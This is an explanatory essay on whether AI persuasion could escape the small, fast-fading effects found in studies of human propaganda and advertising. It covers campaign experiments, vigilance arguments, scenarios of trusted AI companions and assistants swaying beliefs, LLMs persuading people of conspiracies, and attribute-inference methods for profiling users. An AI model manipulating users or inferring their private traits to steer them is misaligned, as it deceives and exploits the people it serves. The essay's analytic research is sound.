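# Would advanced AI change how beliefs spread in ways that experience with human persuasion does not predict?

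## What does the record of human propaganda and advertising show?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most of the debate about it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Governments, churches, firms and political parties were trying to change minds at scale long before such systems existed, and researchers have measured many of their attempts. Forecasts of how AI might affect public opinion can start from that record, but it may not apply to an AI that adapts to each listener and talks to millions at once.

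Views on the power of mass persuasion have changed widely over time. *Persuasion*, a survey of the field evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), traces the pessimistic view to the growth of mass advertising in the late nineteenth century and the propaganda campaigns of the early twentieth. Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that citizens were largely defenceless against persuaders, because in a democracy they must form opinions on matters they cannot experience directly. In the 1940s, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that months of political messages mostly made people surer of the views they already held, and very few switched party. For decades afterwards, most political scientists held that campaigns and mass media had "minimal effects". Studies using better methods have since reopened the question, and the answer depends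 a good deal on the circumstances and on how the effects are measured.

### Terms and yardsticks

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. It includes honest argument and slick advertising, but not payment or force. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, not by giving them reasons they can inspect. Some philosophers define persuasion to exclude manipulation. McKenna does so in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a paper on the ethics of persuasive AI, and counts persuasion as rational only when the persuader offers nothing but reasons and the listener changes their mind because they recognise some of those reasons. The broader definition fits the evidence better, because field studies record whether people changed their vote or what they bought, but rarely whether they did so for good reasons.

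*Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) defines propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends. Propaganda need not be false. A news outlet that reports some offences as "crime" and others as "immigrant crime" can steer its readers' attention without printing anything untrue. Propagandists often work on a population's whole information environment, which is everything people use to learn what is true and what others think, including media, conversations, search and, lately, AI assistants.

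Researchers test whether a message changed anything by comparing people who received it with a control group of similar people whom nobody tried to persuade. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the message is the most likely cause of any later difference. The persuasive effect is the average shift in attitude relative to the control group, in points on a 0–100 scale. If support for a policy averages 54 among people who read an argument for it and 50 among people who did not, the persuasive effect is 4 points.

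For behaviour such as voting or buying, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message who changed their behaviour because of it, among those who would not have acted that way anyway. In symbols,

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

where f is the persuasion rate in per cent. The terms yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who do what the persuader wants, and eT and eC are the shares of those groups whom the message reached. The last term, y0, is the share who would have acted that way with no message at all. Researchers seldom observe y0 and put yC in its place, which is reasonable when the message reached few people in the control group or had little effect.

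Suppose a campaign reaches 40% of the treatment group and none of the control group, and 52% of the treatment group then supports the candidate, compared with 50% of the control group. Because the campaign reached only 40% of the treatment group, the 2-point difference means it raised support among the people it reached by 0.02/0.40, or 5 points. Half of those people would have supported the candidate anyway, so the campaign persuaded 5 of the other 50 in every 100, and f is 10%.

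The persuasion rate can look alarming even when total votes or sales barely change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of mailers that reach a tenth of a population in which 80% already vote. If the mailers raise turnout by 1 point, the persuasion rate is 50%. *Persuasion* and the studies it surveys treat the rate as causal, but according to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the usual measure generally fails to estimate the true causal rate and often overstates it. Persuasion rates are probably best read alongside the raw change in votes or sales.

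### Election campaigns

American elections have supplied the largest body of experiments. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine studies of their own. In all of them, real campaigns chose whom to contact and what to say, by post, telephone, doorstep visit or advertisement. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before a general election changes the vote of about one person in 800. They thought the earlier literature could support a figure of one in 175 at most.

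Earlier studies of whether personal contact persuades voters were few and imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman ran experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers from door to door. Voters first joined a series of online surveys on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a persuasive script or a placebo script, and the researchers used follow-up surveys to compare the two groups. Canvassers using the persuasive script first asked which issue mattered most to the voter, then discussed the candidates' records on it. When Kalla and Broockman combined these results with the earlier studies of personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

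Poor canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, most voters can rely on the label, and by autumn they have already learned what they want to know about the candidates from the media. Primaries and ballot measures don't give voters a party label to rely on, and campaigns do persuade people in those contests.

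Timing matters too. In four campaigns researchers could measure the effect of early contact at once and then again, among the same voters, closer to the election. In three of the four they could also test the same method late in the race. Kalla and Broockman bring the results together, here in approximate percentage points of support:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
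|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the estimates for contact early in a campaign, measured immediately afterward, differ reliably from zero. The television effect disappeared within a week. Most survey experiments on persuasion question people right after the message, outside a live campaign, and they often report significant effects. On this evidence, those effects may be real but disappear before people vote.

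Campaigns sometimes found voters they could persuade late in the race. In Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not realise that the sitting senator disagreed with them. The letters raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points. Working America used its own early experiments to identify responsive voters. In a brief for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimated that this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting by polls and intuition. They are more cautious about this evidence in their academic paper, because the late-campaign estimates rely on comparisons over time, which need stronger assumptions than a randomised experiment, and the few positive results among many null ones could be flukes.

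Averages near zero might also result from large effects in opposite directions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested this possibility in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed new samples of Americans either current presidential campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, a car insurance advertisement. Across 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, the campaign advertisements moved opinion of the candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

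Coppock and colleagues found very little variation in the advertisements' effects by party, by sponsor, between attack and promotion, between contested and safe states, or between primary and general election. They also noted that if journals had printed only the statistically significant experiments, readers would have seen one large success in October and three failures, and theorists would have tried to explain the difference. Some of the older literature on what makes messages effective may have developed this way. It is hard to change minds in a presidential race between two famous candidates, but these viewers watched the advertisement because a survey asked them to and answered questions immediately afterwards, both of which should increase the measured effect.

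Most field experiments measure the effect of one additional contact. A whole campaign might combine many effects that are each too small for these experiments to detect. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge this limitation, and they also had little evidence on television and online advertising.

### Consumer advertising and foreign propaganda

Commercial advertisers have larger budgets and clearer records of results. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the United States. Firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so a simple correlation between advertising and sales overstates the effect of advertising. To avoid this bias, the study made use of how airtime is sold. Stations sell most slots months ahead and in bulk, which makes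 the exact timing and amount of advertising in a given city partly haphazard. After adjusting for differences between stores, seasons and months, the study treated the remaining variation as if it were random.

"TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability" estimates advertising elasticities, the percentage change in present and future sales that follows from 1% more advertising. The mean was 0.023 and the median 0.014, and two thirds of the estimates did not differ statistically from zero. On average, then, 10% more advertising would raise sales by about 0.2%. Reviews of earlier published studies had put the average elasticity above 0.15. A set of household-level experiments from the 1980s, not selected for striking results, gave 0.05 for established products.

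Shapiro and colleagues calculate that the last dollar spent on advertising lost money for more than 80% of the brands they studied, and that the whole advertising schedule paid for itself in only a third of cases. They suggest that firms keep advertising because managers rely on flawed or selectively published studies, or fear for their careers if they show that their own budgets are wasteful. Either way, spending on persuasion is poor evidence that persuasion works. However, the results mostly concern familiar groceries and household goods that buyers have already tried, so they may not apply to unfamiliar products.

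Russia's online campaign of 2016 is the best-known recent case of foreign propaganda. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian state, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimate that its posts may have reached at least 32 million American users of Twitter in eight months. They also surveyed 1,496 users repeatedly and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One per cent of these users accounted for 70% of the exposures to the agency's posts. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

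Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their study covers one platform and could not assign exposure at random, so it cannot rule out small effects. It gives firmer evidence that reach is a poor guide to attention. Although the posts' reach was put at 32 million people, the typical user saw none of them in the last month of the race.

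### Cases of large or lasting influence

Partisan news media have been more persuasive than campaign leaflets. Fox News, a conservative American channel, entered local cable systems between 1996 and 2000, and which systems carried it depended a good deal on chance. Comparing 9,256 towns, DellaVigna and a co-author found that the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 was about half a percentage point higher where cable carried the channel. Because few people watched it, this difference implies a persuasion rate of 11.6%, meaning that the channel won over that share of viewers who were not already Republican voters. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, every major network backed the government party except NTV, an independent station that only some regions received. Votes for the opposition were higher in those regions, with a persuasion rate of 10.2%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow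 conclude that partisan news coverage persuades roughly 10 to 20% of the people it reaches who were not already persuaded.

That result is hard to reconcile with the campaign experiments. The difference is probably that people read a leaflet once but watch a news channel for months or years, and the channel's coverage determines which events they hear about. NTV also dissented from the other large broadcasters, so it gave viewers information they could not easily get elsewhere.

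German radio shows both the power and the limits of a broadcasting monopoly. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) compared places with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. The effect reversed once Hitler was chancellor and his party controlled radio, which then helped the Nazis recruit members and encouraged denunciations of Jews. Joseph Goebbels commissioned a "people's receiver" to carry propaganda into homes. Yet the broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had long been common, and they backfired in places with little history of it.

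The schools and youth organisations of the same regime had a longer-lasting effect. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who grew up under Nazi rule were still much more antisemitic than those born before or after. Committed antisemites were two to three times as common among them as in the whole population. The state had years to indoctrinate these children, at an age when they had few settled opinions that might conflict with what teachers told them, and it punished dissent. It is hard to say how much of the result came from persuasion and how much from coercion. Here too, the indoctrination worked best in districts with an older tradition of prejudice.

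*Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports a lasting change in attitudes that didn't require a monopoly on what people heard. In South Florida, 56 canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes each and encouraged them to take the perspective of transgender people, a method campaigners call deep canvassing. Prejudice fell, and the difference from the control group was still there three months later. In their paper on elections, Kalla and Broockman say that large shifts in public attitudes tend to be gradual, and cite this result as one of a few rapid changes. Conversation alone probably doesn't explain it, because doorstep canvassing in their election studies changed hardly any votes. The Florida conversations also asked people to do some of the thinking themselves, on a subject where they couldn't rely on a party label on a ballot paper.

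### Epistemic vigilance

Average effects may be so small because people filter what they hear. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue that people depend heavily on what others tell them, but that if they believed everything, liars would exploit them and over time they would do better to stop listening. Since people do go on listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that they must have ways of checking sources and arguments before accepting what they are told, which the paper calls epistemic vigilance. People consider whether a speaker is competent and means well, and whether a claim fits what they already think. Hugo Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, applies the idea to propaganda, advertising and demagogues, and concludes that people are far harder to fool than the usual stories about gullible masses suggest.

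McKenna goes further and suspects that there are limits to how persuadable humans are, which better technology may not remove. Some field evidence supports the account. In American elections, newspaper endorsements swayed readers when a paper backed a candidate it would normally have opposed, but had no effect when it backed its usual side, much as one would expect if readers discount for bias.

Other findings in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey fit less well. Financial analysts have a motive to praise a company's shares when their employer also sells banking services to that company. Large traders, who are mostly institutions, ignore these analysts' recommendations to buy. Small traders follow them as readily as they follow other analysts' recommendations, though they could also have known about the conflict of interest. Klincewicz and colleagues describe another weakness, the illusory truth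 effect, in which people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true.

Vigilance is also only one explanation of the small effects. Kalla and Broockman can explain their results without it, because voters who have already heard everything a canvasser might tell them can stay unmoved without being suspicious. The two explanations differ in what they predict about new information from a trusted source. If familiarity was the obstacle, such a message should do well, as the letters in Oregon did. But a vigilant audience might well accept it too, since vigilance only screens out messages that fail its checks. Vigilance predicts resistance to persuaders who seem hostile or careless, but it predicts much less about persuaders who seem neither.

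### Five regularities

Five regularities stand out in this record, and anyone who expects AI to spread beliefs differently is in effect predicting that at least one of them will stop holding.

The average effects of propaganda and advertising are small, and this holds most firmly for choices between familiar options, such as well-known candidates or brands of soap. Persuaders have more success when they ask for an action that people have no strong feelings about. In an experiment in New Haven, doorstep visits had a persuasion rate of 15.6% for turning out to vote, compared with 1.0% for postal reminders. In another experiment, nearly 11% of the households that opened the door gave money to an out-of-state charity that people ranked last of five, so many of them presumably gave because of the person asking rather than the charity. Small effects can still matter in close elections, as Klincewicz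 and colleagues stress.

The effects of persuasion usually fade fast. The clearest evidence is the campaign results, but charity appeals show a similar pattern. When a Swiss fundraiser enclosed four postcards with its letter, 20.6% of recipients donated, compared with 12.2% of those who got no gift. The next year's letter, sent without postcards, showed no lasting benefit. Nazi schooling and deep canvassing are exceptions that need explaining, and they have little in common except that both demanded more than a moment's attention.

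How far persuasion moves people depends on what they already believe. Economists would expect people who know the least to respond the most, and evidence from advertising for a new American yoghurt supports this. One extra commercial a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought the yoghurt, and about a fifth of that effect on households that had. Coppock (2019) argues in a book manuscript, *Persuasion in Parallel*, that everyone who receives persuasive information updates in the same direction and by about the same amount. The two claims are partly compatible, because Democrats and Republicans may hold opposite opinions equally firmly, in which case a new fact should shift both about equally. The backlash against Nazi radio in places with little antisemitism is harder to reconcile with Coppock's claim.

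Rival messages cancel out, perhaps because people who have already heard the competing arguments get little from hearing one of them again. Kalla and Broockman's evidence fits this mechanism. They reject the more familiar explanation for their results, that each side's advertising is powerful but undoes the other's. An opponent cannot aim a reply at an experiment's treatment group without knowing who is in it, so if campaign contact had much force, the difference between the treatment and control groups would show it. The mechanism would also explain why persuasion works early in a race, before the other messages arrive, and why control over broadcasting was so valuable to the governments that had it.

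Finally, attention is scarce. The economist Herbert Simon made this point in 1971 about managers with too many reports to read, and Klincewicz and colleagues extend it to anyone with an internet connection. Much persuasion fails because it never reaches people or gets their attention. In New Haven, the canvassers spoke to only 27% of the households on their list. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the Twitter users whom Eady and colleagues studied had on average about four posts a day from Russian accounts in their feeds, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

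## Why might that record not apply to AI?

People did all the persuading in that record, and they worked under limits. Canvassers cost money and get tired, and a television advertisement makes the same case to everyone who sees it. The argument that AI could break with the record starts from these limits and has four steps:

1. Every persuader in the record worked under limits on labour, knowledge and skill.
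2. Some of the five regularities may exist because of those limits, whatever people are like as listeners.
3. AI removes or loosens some of the limits.
4. The regularities that depend on those limits may therefore fail when AI does the persuading.

Most of the disagreement is about step 2. All the speakers were human, so it is hard to tell from the record whether effects were small because the speakers were unpersuasive or because the listeners were resistant.

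### Early versions of the argument

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, had raised this worry by 2020, before ChatGPT was released. He imagined systems that could take any conclusion and any audience and produce the arguments most likely to convince that audience. He thought people could then no longer join a discussion without risking their values. Daniel Kokotajlo developed the idea that year in an essay called "Persuasion Tools", which covered everything from software for analysing audiences to chatbots and "coaches" that advise a human persuader. He argued that some strategies work only after long refinement on a particular kind of listener. No human has enough conversations to refine them, but a system with records of millions of conversations might be able to. Kokotajlo expected slow progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in how well societies reason together.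 He gave a 5% chance that this problem matters more than AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed case in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. She accepted that canvassing does little, and noted that only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But she argued that persuaders are short of time for personal conversation, and that friends and partners probably influence people much more than campaigns do, though good data on this is hard to find. She then estimated the chance that each of three systems would become technically possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

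- A highly competent persuader (15%) would have an even chance of becoming someone's most trusted source of information for the next few days, even if that person knew it might be lying.
- A companion (30%) would have an even chance of forming an emotional bond over some months, and would then sway opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner.
- An assistant (30%) would have an even chance of becoming the adviser its user prefers to friends on questions where the user can't check the answer.

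Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". AI companions and assistants would gain their influence through regular use, so the small effect of a single doorstep visit is poor evidence of how much influence they would have.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) listed reasons on both sides. An AI might persuade better than a person because it can draft many replies and choose the most promising. It doesn't tire, has less reputation to protect, costs less per conversation and can learn from all its users. It can also play a role, such as a therapist, and listeners may then assume it has a therapist's expertise.

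An AI also has disadvantages as a persuader. It has no body language to help people decide whether to trust it, and no experience of its own, so its restaurant review is worth less than a diner's. People may distrust a new technology or the company behind it, though some may trust machines more than people. Burtell and Woodside also thought it an open question whether people conform to an AI's views in private conversation as they do to the views of those around them. Since they wrote, systems that speak aloud have weakened the point about body language, but the point about experience still holds.

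### Six limits on human persuaders

| Limit | What AI might change | Regularities the limit might explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of labour | Long, frequent conversations become cheap | Small effects, fast fading |
| One message for many people | Each listener gets answers to their own objections | Small effects, dependence on existing beliefs |
| Little knowledge of each listener | The system can use what a person has told it | Dependence on existing beliefs, rival messages cancelling out |
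| Fatigue and reputation | Patience doesn't run out, and a fake persona has no good name to lose | Small effects, fast fading |
| Slow learning from results | Many versions can compete across many conversations | Small effects |
| A human range of tactics | Automated search might find methods nobody has used | Small effects, dependence on existing beliefs |

Labour costs are the most obvious of these limits. A campaign that pays people by the hour can usually afford only brief contact and seldom returns, which could explain both why effects are small and why they fade. Barnes points out that a persuader can maintain its influence without changing anyone's mind for good, if people trust it enough to come back before the last effect wears off. However, repetition alone seems to achieve little. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable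 American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If frequent contact with an AI works better, it is probably because people can have a conversation with it.

In conversation, a persuader can personalise a message by fitting it to what they know about the recipient. A company that hires a celebrity can't film a separate advertisement for each customer, as Burtell and Woodside observe, but a chatbot can write a separate appeal for each user. If people resist messages because the messages don't address their actual reasons for what they believe, personalisation should make existing beliefs less of an obstacle. It might also stop rival messages from cancelling each other out, because a system that knew which arguments a voter had already heard could look for a new one.

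The evidence that personalised messages are more persuasive is mixed. Burtell and Woodside cite a survey in which 76% of customers found impersonal recommendations frustrating, but that doesn't show that personalised ones are better at changing minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the experimental findings on personalised AI persuasion as conflicting. The advertising experiments by Coppock and colleagues suggest that targeting viewers by party makes ads little more persuasive, but tailoring a message to one person could still have a larger effect.

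Fatigue limits how often people try to persuade each other. In Burtell and Woodside's example, a doctor who wants a patient to exercise sees them every few months, while an AI could check in as often as works best. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first developed by Microsoft in China, averaged 23 exchanges per session in its developers' own study, compared with nine in text conversations between people. It is less certain that AI would escape the limits set by reputation. People who lie risk losing the trust of everyone who finds out, and lying from a fake account carries little of that risk. But listeners also use reputation to decide whom to believe, so a speaker without one is easier to ignore. Companies that sell AI systems do have reputations, which Burtell and Woodside note gives them an economic reason to avoid obvious falsehoods, but a weaker one to avoid plausible ones.

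Even rich persuaders often don't know what works. Many of the firms that Shapiro and colleagues studied kept buying advertising that lost money. An AI could learn faster, and Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system in training. But she concedes that what people say right after a conversation is a poor guide to what they believe or will do later. Early campaign contact mostly produced shifts that vanished before election day, so a system trained on immediate answers might only learn to produce shifts that don't last. Follow-up surveys would help, but they are slower and cost more.

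Finally, human persuaders have drawn on roughly the same tactics, and listeners have had a long time to get used to them. Barnes guesses that skill at persuasion consists mostly of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and faked empathy or group membership, all of which machine learning should be good at imitating. If so, AI would matter mainly because it makes old methods less expensive to use. She also notes that people have searched for stronger methods before without much success, as in MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, although she suspects that it was not well run.

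None of the six limits explains why attention is scarce. Cheaper messages don't give people more time to read them, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that long exchanges full of information, in which AI persuades best, may be the hardest to achieve outside experiments. People who worry about AI persuasion have one good answer, which is that users seek out AI companions and assistants for their own reasons. These systems don't have to compete for attention as a leaflet does, because the user has already started the conversation.

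### The case from the listener's side

If the regularities come from listeners, through their vigilance, existing beliefs and limited attention, a better speaker doesn't remove them.

Hugo Mercier gave an evolutionary version of this reply in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He thinks human ancestors probably started out distrustful, as chimpanzees are today, rather than starting out gullible and gradually learning to resist liars. A chimpanzee will generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Epistemic vigilance let humans accept far more information from each other, and Mercier now calls it "open vigilance" because it lets people accept good arguments and trusted sources. When people can't question a speaker or tell where a claim comes from, they tend to ignore whatever conflicts with their views. On this account, large amounts of clever text from unknown sources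 should make people more stubborn.

One objection is that these habits evolved in a world without AI, just as human appetites evolved in a world without junk food. Mercier accepts the mismatch but thinks it is modest. Even overweight people, he says, miss their calorie target by only about 10%. That is less reassuring than he seems to intend, because a small daily surplus is enough to make someone overweight, and small errors of belief might build up the same way.

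Simon and Altay put more weight on prior beliefs. People often form party loyalties early in life and judge later information by them, and they tend to favour their own beliefs over what others tell them even when they have no reason to think they know more. Repetition doesn't reliably overcome this. In one study they cite, repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. An AI could repeat a claim indefinitely, but the study suggests the effect would depend on whether listeners trusted the source.

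Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that demand limits the spread of misinformation much more than supply does. False stories are already free and plentiful, but most people see few of them, and those who read a lot of them usually went looking. Reliable news outlets can use AI too, and they start with a far larger audience. For misinformation to gain overall, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content.

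This is a strong case against the fear that cheap false articles will overwhelm public opinion. It applies less to Barnes's companion or assistant, which people would choose to use and might come to trust. "Misinformation reloaded" set aside chatbots that form relationships with people as speculative. Two years later, Simon and Altay included such relationships among six common arguments about AI and elections, and accepted that conversations with language models can change opinions on subjects such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. They suggested that the models persuade by offering facts and targeted counterarguments, and so may be most persuasive when the evidence supports them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, that the models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy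 theories.

The answer may depend on trust. Simon and Altay cite 2024 survey results in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, and 7% used it for that. They expect trust to grow as the systems become more accurate. Vigilance would then protect people less, because even vigilant people accept claims from sources they trust. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) hypothesizes that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them traits that bypass vigilance altogether. Mercier told his interviewer that he might be underestimating language models because he didn't know much about them.

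### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on AI persuasion often conflate three claims. AI might be better than people at the same methods of persuasion, it might use different methods, or it might change who else tries to persuade people.

AI may persuade people as humans do, through arguments, facts and rapport, but more effectively. Direct contests between AI and human persuaders can test this, provided that both argue for the same positions to similar audiences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of any overall difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat even elite debaters. When they limited it to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. That is good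 evidence for step 2 of the argument in one respect, since the debaters seem to have been held back by how much they could write. But AI could win every such contest and still produce effects that fade within a week. To find out whether the regularities of human persuasion fail for AI, researchers would have to follow people for months while rival campaigns were also trying to reach them.

AI might influence people by routes that human persuaders have never had, such as advising someone daily for years or using tactics no person has thought of. The influence might also be unintended. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although nobody at Google had meant it to persuade him. Contests between AI and human persuaders can't test for such influence well, because there may be no human equivalent to compare it with.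 Better evidence would be influence that grows the longer people use a system, or successful methods that skilled human persuaders can neither recognise nor copy. Wardle (2026) observes that research on using language models to counter false beliefs has relied mostly on short-term changes of attitude in randomised trials. Such trials could easily miss a slow effect, so the lack of evidence for one is only weak evidence against it so far.

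AI could also change who runs persuasion campaigns, even if it is no more persuasive than existing campaign material. Burtell and Woodside expect power to move towards whoever has money, personal data and AI expertise, and away from groups that rely on volunteers. Governments that already employ large numbers of propagandists may gain less. Barnes cites an estimate that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the country's total, so labour costs have done little to stop that government from campaigning on a large scale. The relevant evidence is about who runs campaigns, what they spend to reach each person and whether their opponents adopt the same tools. Simon and Altay's point about attention also applies here, since new persuaders change little if nobody listens to them. The companies that run popular assistants already have an audience, and Burtell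 and Woodside worry that people's beliefs could come to depend on the few who control such systems. Researchers could look for this by tracking whether the opinions of people who rely on the same assistant become more alike over time.

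## How well can AI systems model a person's mind?

Much of the argument that experience with human persuasion won't predict AI's effects assumes that AI can know its listeners better than a canvasser or an advertiser can. To do that, it needs a model of what a listener believes, wants and is likely to do in response to a message. Claims that AI can "read" people conflate four abilities: inferring someone's traits from what they write, predicting how groups respond, predicting how one individual responds, and tracking what a person believes during a conversation. Current systems are good at inferring traits and predicting groups, but much worse at predicting individuals. Research on tracking beliefs has only just begun. Whether any of these abilities makes an AI more persuasive is a separate question.

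### Inferring traits from writing

Software that guessed personal traits from text used to need many labelled examples of each trait. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that general-purpose language models could guess traits without those examples. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The clues were often incidental, such as a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", which meant the writer probably drove in Melbourne. The researchers scored the models against answers supplied by human readers, so the figures describe people whose comments revealed enough for a careful reader to infer the attributes.

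The method is easy to repeat. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes it formally. An attacker puts a person's text into a standard prompt, asks the model for a list of attributes and counts how many are correct. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Staab and colleagues found that two defences, anonymising the text first and training the model to behave well, gave only limited protection. The survey also describes work on inferring traits from images, where more capable models guessed more accurately. That suggests the ability will grow as models improve, even if nobody works on it specifically.

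Newer tests require harder inferences. In *InferPriv* (2026), a model is given a single message and has up to three guesses at the private fact behind it. The guess must name the underlying attribute, so guessing that the writer needs a lift doesn't count. Real assistants have far more than one message to work with, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites evidence that what people reveal accumulates over repeated conversations. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which language models inferred the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, from free-form chats better than earlier purpose-built systems did.

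A chatbot may also infer traits of its user without being asked to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues looked for such inferences inside a chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model converts the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers generated conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class, then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that guess an attribute from a weighted sum of the activations. The probes could recover all four attributes from conversations not used in their training.

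That result shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model used it, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction that a probe associated with a particular trait, such as being wealthier. The chatbot then answered the same question as if the user were richer. Their dashboard displays these hidden estimates and lets the user correct them. However, other language models wrote the training conversations, which probably made the imaginary users more stereotyped than real ones. Inferring four demographic traits is also much less than inferring what somebody believes or wants.

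### Predicting how groups respond

A campaign choosing between two leaflets needs to know only which one works better on average. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict such average effects. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. For each experiment, they gave GPT-4 the profile of an imaginary respondent, the material real participants saw, and the question with its answer scale. They averaged the simulated answers under each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect.

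In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model wasn't simply remembering results. Pooled forecasts from people were about as accurate as GPT-4's.

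However, a model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their size badly wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the true value. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the paper that GPT-4 made roughly this mistake. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. A persuader can still use such predictions to pick the best of several messages, but not to judge whether that message is worth sending.

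GPT-4 also did less well outside ordinary survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues tried it on 15 megastudies, very large studies that test many interventions side by side. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results, though about as strongly as those of pooled experts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that correlations were low for field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* summarises another team's study, in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of published field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. It did worse on studies about gender or from outside the West. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated answers can resemble real survey data and still get the effect of an intervention wrong.

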